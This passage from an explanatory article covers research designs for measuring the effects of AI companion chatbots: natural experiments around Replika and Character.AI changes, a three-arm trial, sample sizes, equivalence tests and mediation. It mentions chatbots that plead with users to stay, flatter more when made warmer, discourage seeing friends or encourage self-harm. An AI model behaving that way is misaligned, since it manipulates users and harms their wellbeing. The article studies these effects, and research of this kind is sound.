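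Both estimates depend on the forecast. Youth suicide had been rising for years, and if a forecast underestimates the rise, the difference will be counted as an effect of the series. Daniel Romer reanalyzed Bridge's data in 2020, accounting for the national trend, and found that the April increase among boys was no larger than the one in March, before the release. Bridge's team had suggested that a trailer might explain the March rise.

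The two original studies also differ on who was affected. Bridge's team found a significant increase only among boys, although the main character is a girl, while Niederkrotenthaler's found a larger percentage increase among girls. Death records don't show who had watched the series. Similar disputes could arise over chatbots, because a worldwide launch or update also leaves researchers with only a forecast to compare against.

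### When companies change a companion

Companies have already changed chatbots overnight for large numbers of people. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiles 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a platform altered, restricted or ended something people used for companionship. Eleven were withdrawals, such as the closure of the Soulmate app. In others, the company kept the product running but removed or limited features. Replika removed erotic roleplay in February 2023, and Character.AI limited users under 18 to two hours a day and later ended their open-ended chats.

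The reason for a change affects how useful it is as a natural experiment. Fifteen of the 30 changes were made at least partly for safety or to comply with laws or other companies' rules. If a company restricts a chatbot because its users are getting into trouble, the trouble may ease afterward for other reasons, and the restriction will appear to have worked. A shutdown for lack of money is less prone to this problem. Embodied, which made the children's companion robot Moxie, closed its service after a funding round collapsed, which had nothing to do with how any particular child was behaving.

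To measure how users reacted, Do and colleagues collected 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from the platforms' forums for 19 of the events, covering the 90 days before each change and the 14 days after. Software classified each one for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts, and scored the emotional tone of words about grief. Forums on films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa assistant helped account for wider trends.

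On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10% when a change took effect, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 12%. If 2% of posts expressed suicidal thoughts before a change, about 2.2% would afterward. The interval for the 12% increase includes zero, although the effect passed the researchers' test for direction. This increase was larger when a change removed something users relied on to maintain the relationship.

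Two features of the data may exaggerate these averages. First, unless a change cut off access completely, the list included it only if users had publicly objected. Second, the mix of people posting changes after such an event. If upset users arrive to complain and contented ones stay away, the share of distressed posts rises even if nobody becomes more distressed.

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a similar study by Julian De Freitas's team, which analyzed 54,861 posts from the 30 days before and after two updates. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum after the removal of erotic roleplay, and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum after GPT-5 replaced a warmer model in August 2025. Some users wrote that their companion was "gone". Replika made its change after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors, but the change also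 applied to adults in other countries, for whom it was close to an outside event.

Posts like these are good evidence that some people had become attached to the companion, but they don't show how it had affected the rest of their lives, because neither study recorded whether users saw friends, slept or went to work before or after the change. A man who writes that he is devastated might spend the next month alone or start calling his brother again.

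### Using Character.AI's limits on teenagers

In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats with minors by late November. American high school seniors include both 17- and 18-year-olds, and schools record their birth dates and daily attendance. Researchers could compare the change in absences among seniors who were still 17 with the change among those who had already turned 18. Many schools let 18-year-olds sign their own absence notes, so researchers would also need to subtract the difference between these changes in earlier senior classes.

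Attendance is only one possible record, and others come closer to the claims about companions.

| Record | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| School absences and lateness | Withdrawal from school, or lost sleep | Illness and holidays also change them |
| Phone activity after midnight | Lost sleep | Requires consent, and a phone can be idle while its owner is awake |
| Sports and youth club registers | Less time with other people | Miss informal meetings with friends |
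| Emergency visits for self-harm | Severe harm | Too rare to detect small changes |

The most obvious problem with the comparison is that users may move to another chatbot. Do and colleagues cite a study of 58 Soulmate users, many of whom tried to recreate their companion on another platform. If most teenagers did the same, the ban would change which app they used but hardly change how they spent their evenings. Some 17-year-olds had probably also told Character.AI they were older. Finding no change in attendance would then be weak evidence that companion chats have no effect on it.

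The timing makes the effect even harder to measure. The company cut teenagers' hours before it ended their chats, so some of the effect could appear before the deadline. The deadline fell just before the winter holidays. Distress at losing a companion might keep some students at home in the first weeks, hiding a benefit that appears in the spring.

Even a large effect on users could vanish in the average for a whole class. Suppose 5% of 17-year-olds used the app regularly, and that stopping would save each of them two days of absence a year. If 60% of them moved to a similar chatbot instead, the average 17-year-old's absences would fall by

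0.05 × 0.40 × 2 = 0.04 days

If absences have a standard deviation of 10 days, reliably detecting that difference would take about a million students in each age group. With attendance records linked to the accounts of consenting users, the expected difference would be 0.8 days and about 2,500 in each group would be enough. (The figures are invented, but they show why schoolwide records alone would probably miss the effect.)

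Researchers would also need phone logs or a survey to find out who had moved to another chatbot. They could then recover the two days by dividing the 0.8 days by the 40% who stopped, provided the ban affected absences only by getting people to stop, and not through distress at losing the companion.

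## Designing a study that measures both effects

One trial can test both whether a companion app makes its users see friends less and whether it is habit-forming. The trial needs three groups instead of two, and researchers have to keep taking measurements after the assigned use ends. The numbers in the example below are invented.

Researchers recruit adults who have tried both companion apps and word games but use neither regularly, and randomly assign them to three arms for twelve weeks. One arm talks to a companion app for an hour a day, another plays word games for an hour a day, and the third uses neither. Software on the phone locks each product after 60 minutes, and participants must reach 60 minutes to be paid, so both products take up the same time. Every evening, participants in all three arms report how many friends they met that day. Then the payments and restrictions end, and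 the phones log use for another month.

| | Companion app | Word games | No product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes a day during the trial | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Meetings with friends per week during the trial | 4.5 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Minutes a day in the month after payments end | 25 on the app | 12 on the games | 3 on the app, 2 on the games |

The row on meetings gives three estimates:

- Total effect of the app: 4.5 − 5.0 = −0.5 meetings a week
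- Displacement (games against no product): 4.6 − 5.0 = −0.4
- Carry-over (app against games): 4.5 − 4.6 = −0.1

Without the games arm, the trial would show a loss of half a meeting a week but not what to do about it. A time limit could recover most of the loss, while rewriting the character could recover at most a fifth. A trial with only two arms can also miss effects that cancel out. If the character persuaded its users to call their friends, carry-over could be +0.4, and the app would seem to have no effect. The Replika trial, by contrast, compared an app with word games but had no arm without either.

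The last row measures habit. People who had used the app for twelve weeks went on using it for 25 minutes a day, compared with 3 minutes among people the researchers had kept away from it, so the assigned use raised later use by 22 minutes a day. Assigned use of the games raised later use of them by 10 minutes. The app is more habit-forming than the games, even though the trial assigned equal time to each.

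Researchers can also combine the estimates. An hour of use a day displaces an estimated 0.4 meetings a week, so if displacement is proportional to time, the remaining 25 minutes displace about 0.17 (0.4 × 25/60). Researchers should therefore keep counting meetings during the last month. If the gap in meetings is much larger than 0.17, something besides current use is keeping people apart. Friends may have stopped calling, for example.

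### What the subtraction assumes

The most important assumption is that equal minutes displace the same activities. Suppose people play word games on the train and talk to the companion in the evening, when their friends are free. An hour of the app would then displace more meetings than an hour of games, even if nothing the character says matters. If the app displaced 0.5 meetings and had no carry-over, the table would look the same, and the researchers would wrongly attribute the last 0.1 to the character's words. They can reduce this risk by fixing both the time of day and the number of minutes, and by asking people what they would otherwise have been doing.

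The two products may still replace different occasions. Someone who would have phoned a friend for advice may ask the chatbot instead, but people would phone a friend for a crossword clue less often. The researchers should decide before they see the data whether to count this difference as displacement or carry-over, since that is partly a matter of definition.

The games must also have no carry-over of their own. Friends compare Wordle scores, and if that leads them to meet more often, the games arm will understate displacement and overstate the app's carry-over.

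As in the recommender experiments, the subtraction also assumes that one participant's assignment doesn't affect another's behavior. If Farah, in the app arm, stops going out with Gus, in the no-product arm, both lose a meeting and the gap between the arms doesn't change. Such effects can be large. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on American Facebook users in which a message that let people share that they had voted produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through their friends. Counting only the direct effect would have captured less than a fifth of the total.

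Assigning whole groups of friends to the same arm deals with this but requires more people, because friends resemble one another and five friends therefore provide less information than five strangers. If the number of meetings correlates at 0.2 within groups of five, the trial needs 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as many people.

Twelve weeks may also be too short for an effect that builds up slowly. Adding a survey a year later would cost little compared with the rest of the trial.

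### How many people it takes

To compare two arms of equal size, researchers need about

*n* = 15.7 / *d*²

people in each, where *d* is the effect in standard deviations. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is really there, and the 2 reflects the noise from two groups. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, rounded the number to 16 and recommended memorizing it.

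Suppose the number of meetings per week has a standard deviation of 2.5.

| Effect | Meetings per week | *d* | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | −0.5 | 0.20 | about 390 |
| Displacement | −0.4 | 0.16 | about 610 |
| Carry-over | −0.1 | 0.04 | about 9,800 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people, so detecting the carry-over, which is a fifth of the total effect here, takes 25 times as many as detecting the total. The habit is much easier to detect. If later use has a standard deviation of 40 minutes, the app's extra 22 minutes make *d* equal to 0.55, and about 50 people per arm are enough. A study can therefore be large enough to show that an app is habit-forming but far too small to measure how its characters affect friendships.

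These figures are for people who finish, so a trial that expects to lose a fifth of its participants should recruit a quarter more. If people's meeting counts before and during the trial correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the earlier count cuts the required sample by about half, because it removes differences between people that existed before the trial. Detecting carry-over would still take about 5,000 people per arm.

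Severe harms need even larger trials. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the calculation uses the rates in the two arms, *p*₁ and *p*₂:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

If an app doubled the yearly rate of psychosis from 1 to 2 in 10,000, a year-long trial would need about 235,000 people per arm, with roughly 24 cases expected in the control group and 47 among app users. No university could run a trial that large. A company with millions of users could randomize that many people, but it would need hospital records to count the cases.

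### When finding nothing counts as evidence

Suppose the trial has 390 people per arm, enough to detect the total effect, and the difference between the app and the games isn't statistically significant. A headline might say that chatbots' words have no effect on friendships. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) looked through 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect" and found that nearly all relied on a nonsignificant result. But a result can also be nonsignificant because the trial was too small to detect an effect.

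An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. Researchers choose the smallest effect they care about, then run two one-sided tests, one against a harm of that size and one against an equal benefit. If both tests reject, the researchers conclude that the effect lies between these two limits. The same conclusion follows if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between them.

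Suppose the smallest loss worth worrying about is a quarter of a meeting a week, or about one a month. The table shows what the trial could conclude about carry-over at three trial sizes if the estimate were −0.1 each time.

| People per arm | 90% interval for carry-over | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 390 | −0.39 to 0.19 | Could be zero or large enough to matter |
| 3,400 | −0.20 to 0.00 | Too small to matter, and may be zero |
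| 9,800 | −0.16 to −0.04 | Real, but too small to matter |

If the true loss is 0.1 meetings, a trial with about 3,400 people per arm would have an 80% chance of showing that the loss is smaller than a quarter of a meeting. If the true carry-over were zero, about 1,700 per arm would be enough. A trial with 3,400 per arm is still large, but it is a third of the size needed to show that the loss exists at all. A parent or a regulator may only need to know that the loss is below a quarter of a meeting.

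Researchers who choose the limit after seeing the data can make almost any result look negligible. Lakens suggests that when theory and practice offer no guidance, researchers can use the smallest effect their sample can reliably detect. That suits a study of an obscure laboratory effect better than one of possible harm. With 100 people per arm, it would set the limit at 0.41 SD, so in this example losing one meeting with friends every week would count as negligible. Pain researchers have a better method, according to *Making 'null effects' informative*. For lower back pain, they use a limit of 9 points on a 100-point scale because that is where patients start to say that they feel slightly better. Researchers could likewise ask people how many evenings with friends they would have to lose before they noticed.

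In a trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm versions of a chatbot changed emotional health by 0.00 SD compared with cold versions (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05). If 0.1 SD is the smallest change that matters, this is evidence that warmth had no meaningful effect over four weeks of short conversations. Discussing emotional topics instead of politics worsened emotional health by 0.06 SD (−0.11 to −0.01), an effect that is probably real but very small.

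### Features do more than add minutes

Companies constantly test features on randomly chosen users, and researchers may be tempted to use the results as evidence. For example, a company might give half its users a character that pleads with them to stay, and find that they use the app for 20 minutes a day more than the other half and see friends 0.2 times a week less. A researcher might divide the second difference by the first, conclude that each extra minute a day reduces meetings with friends by 0.01 a week, and predict that an hour a day reduces them by 0.6.

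Economists call this an instrumental variable analysis. It uses the feature to change how much time people spend on the app, and treats any change in meetings as the result of that time. This requires the exclusion restriction, which *An introduction to instrumental variable assumptions, validation and estimation* defines as the condition that the instrument affects the outcome only through the exposure, in this case time on the app. Random assignment doesn't guarantee this. For example, a character that pleads with people to stay may also make them feel guilty about going out, which is carry-over rather than an effect of time on the app.

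In the three-arm example, an hour of use displaced 0.4 meetings, so 20 minutes should displace about 0.13. If the pleading character reduced meetings by 0.2, about a third of that reduction came from what it said, and a regulator who capped minutes based on the researcher's estimate would see a smaller benefit than expected.

Kirk and colleagues' trial shows that the worry is realistic, since warmer chatbots left people more attached even though every version had the same schedule of conversations. Warmth also affected what the model said. In tests across a slightly wider range of settings than the trial used, its sycophancy score rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest, so a company trying to test only friendliness would have unknowingly tested flattery as well.

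*Understanding the Assumptions Underlying Instrumental Variable Analyses* explains that researchers can sometimes disprove the exclusion restriction but never confirm it. One check is to study users who already reach a daily time limit, because the feature can't raise their minutes. If they see friends less after getting the pleading character, minutes aren't the only way the feature affects offline behavior. Finding no such drop would be consistent with the restriction.

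A better intervention, such as a larger or smaller daily allowance of free messages, would change how long people use the product without changing the conversation itself. Researchers could also randomize time and conversation together, giving people either 20 or 60 minutes a day and either a character that encourages seeing friends or one that never mentions them. In this factorial design, every participant contributes to both comparisons, because the effect of time is averaged over the two characters and the effect of the character is averaged over the two time limits.

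### Mediation without a second randomization

Now suppose the claim is longer: the app makes people lonely because it keeps them from their friends. Meetings with friends are then a mediator, a step between the cause and the outcome. The usual analysis multiplies two numbers. In the example, the app costs 0.5 meetings a week. If each extra meeting goes with 0.2 SD less loneliness, the app raises loneliness through lost meetings by

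0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 SD.

Random assignment supports the 0.5, but the 0.2 is an ordinary correlation, because participants chose how often to go out, as they did in the ChatGPT deactivation trial. If good moods explain half the correlation, the true figure is 0.05. If they explain all of it, the app reduces how often people meet without making them lonelier. The bias can also run the other way, since people may arrange to see friends because they feel lonely.

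Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, show that randomizing only the treatment reveals little about a mediator. For an outcome and a mediator that each take two values, they calculated the full range of indirect effects that a trial's results allow without further assumptions. The range always includes zero, so the trial can't show whether the indirect effect is positive or negative. Adjusting for measured variables helps only if the researchers measured every variable that affects both the mediator and the outcome.

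*The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative* notes that leading journals of social and personality psychology rarely publish an issue without a mediation analysis. It proposes adding or removing parts of the treatment instead and seeing how the outcome changes. The games arm does this by keeping the time spent the same and removing the companion.

To test the longer claim, researchers also need to randomize meetings, for example by offering half the people in each arm a weekly voucher for a meal with a friend. Comparing loneliness between people with and without vouchers would show the effect of additional meetings, at least on those who go out because the meal is free. Imai and colleagues call this an encouragement design. It has its own exclusion restriction, that the voucher must affect loneliness only by getting people to meet. A free meal may cheer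 people up by itself, so the offer should be modest.

A single randomization is enough to show that the app reduces meetings or that it raises loneliness, since each is a total effect. The extra work is needed only to show that the app raises loneliness because it reduces meetings.

### Protecting the participants

A trial of possible harm assigns some people to something that may harm them. In their trial, Kirk and colleagues looked for people whose sadness at the end of conversations grew while their enjoyment declined. They estimated that one additional person showed this pattern for every 23 who got a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. At that rate, an app arm of 390 people would include about 17 who wouldn't otherwise have developed it. The pattern comes from ratings over four weeks and isn't a diagnosis, but a consent form should mention it.

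Their safeguards are a reasonable minimum. Every conversation had a button for reporting harm, which ended the session and alerted the researchers. Participants used it only to report technical problems. They received a debriefing each week and information about relationships with AI at the end.

Excluding people with a history of psychosis or recent suicidal thoughts makes a trial safer, but the lawsuits and case reports are mostly about them, so a reassuring result wouldn't apply to the people of most concern. Assigning them an hour a day with a companion would be hard to defend. Researchers could instead study vulnerable people who already use a companion app and randomly offer some of them a change that is likely to help, such as a character that encourages them to contact friends, or support in cutting down. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that ethical concerns are one reason researchers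 so often take products away instead of handing them out. Children can't consent for themselves, so natural experiments such as Character.AI's ban may be the best evidence available for them.

Researchers should set stopping rules for individual participants in advance. These should specify what ends the assigned use, for example a depression score above a set threshold or any mention of a plan for suicide, and who will contact the person that day. The person's data should stay in their randomly assigned arm, because excluding people who got worse would make the app look safer.

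An independent committee should see the trial's results by arm, but the researchers should not. If the committee tested for a difference five times at the usual 5% level, the chance of a false alarm would rise to about 14%, so trials normally require much stronger evidence to stop early. Waiting for that evidence takes too long when the events are severe. Three hospital admissions in the app arm and none in the others would be far from conclusive, but one transcript in which the character encouraged self-harm should be enough to pause the trial.

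Ending a trial can also hurt participants. When Kirk and colleagues offered participants extra time at the end of the month to say goodbye to their chatbot, 44% took it. People who have grown attached may need a gradual reduction instead of a sudden cutoff, and researchers would then have to start the persistence test after the reduction ends.

### What companies would have to share

Independent researchers can ask people about their friends, but only companies can see everything that happens in the product. A trial like the one described here would need, with participants' consent:

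- daily minutes, messages and session times for each person, including after the trial
- the version of the model and the features that each person had on each day
- labels for the content of conversations, such as whether a character discouraged someone from seeing friends, which researchers could check against a sample of transcripts
- the results of the company's own tests of engaging features, including any follow-up after a test ended

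Researchers have had to work without most of these. Zhang and colleagues followed Character.AI users for a year and couldn't tell whether the company had changed its models during that time. Only about half of Zhao and colleagues' participants volunteered their usage records, whereas a company could provide records for everyone who consented at the start.

The most practical arrangement would be for the company to randomize the product and supply the logs, while outside researchers would register the analysis, survey people about their lives offline and publish the results whatever they were. A sample of 9,800 per arm is small for a product with millions of users.

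Companies have little reason to share usage data voluntarily. Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias propose a way to give them one, which the University of Cambridge describes as "minimum viable evidence". If a company obstructed independent research and kept its own safety tests secret, regulators would need less evidence of harm before they started testing possible remedies. Companies could object that this punishes them for silence and not for harm, but the lower threshold would apply only to testing remedies, and a company that thinks its product is safe could raise it again by opening its records. *From social media to artificial intelligence* (Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should deal with the recurring weaknesses of studies on young people and the internet before the coming wave of AI studies repeats them, and better access to usage data would be a good first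 step.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

The table lists the least that would justify stating each claim as a finding. A regulator or a parent may reasonably act on less.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | What people often offer instead |
|---|---|---|
| A feature makes people use the app more | Random assignment of the feature, with logged use | Rising minutes per user |
| The app is habit-forming | A randomized, temporary change in use, with use logged after it ends | Heavy use, or scores on an addiction questionnaire |
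| People use the app more than they want to | Choices that show it, such as setting limits on their own future use | Survey answers about feeling addicted |
| The app makes people see friends less | Randomized access or a sound natural experiment, with meetings counted in both groups | A correlation between use and loneliness |
| Time on the app crowds out friends | The same, plus randomized minutes or a comparison product that takes equal time | Hours of use |
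| What the character says drives friends away | Randomized content with equal minutes, and behavior measured outside the app | Transcripts, or opinions right after a chat |
| The app makes people lonely by keeping them from friends | Randomized access, plus a separate randomization of meetings | A mediation analysis |
| The app causes a rare, severe harm | Records from hundreds of thousands of people, with a comparison group | A count of cases |
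| The app has no meaningful effect | An interval that excludes the smallest effect that matters | A nonsignificant result |

For a published claim of harm, seven questions cover most of what can go wrong:

1. What did people do outside the product, and who recorded it?
2. Did chance decide who used the product, or did the users?
3. What was the comparison group doing with the same time?
4. If the claim is about content, were the minutes equal?
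5. If the claim is about habit, did anyone measure use after the incentive or restriction ended?
6. How large is the effect in ordinary units, and how large or small could it be according to the interval?
7. How many people dropped out of each group, and did the researchers fix their main analysis beforehand?

The subtitle of Zhang and colleagues' paper is "Sustained AI Companionship Predicts Lower Well-Being Through Lower Human Interaction". Their survey supports "predicts", even though it randomized nothing. But "through" describes a mechanism, and supporting it would require a study that randomizes both the chatting and the time with people.
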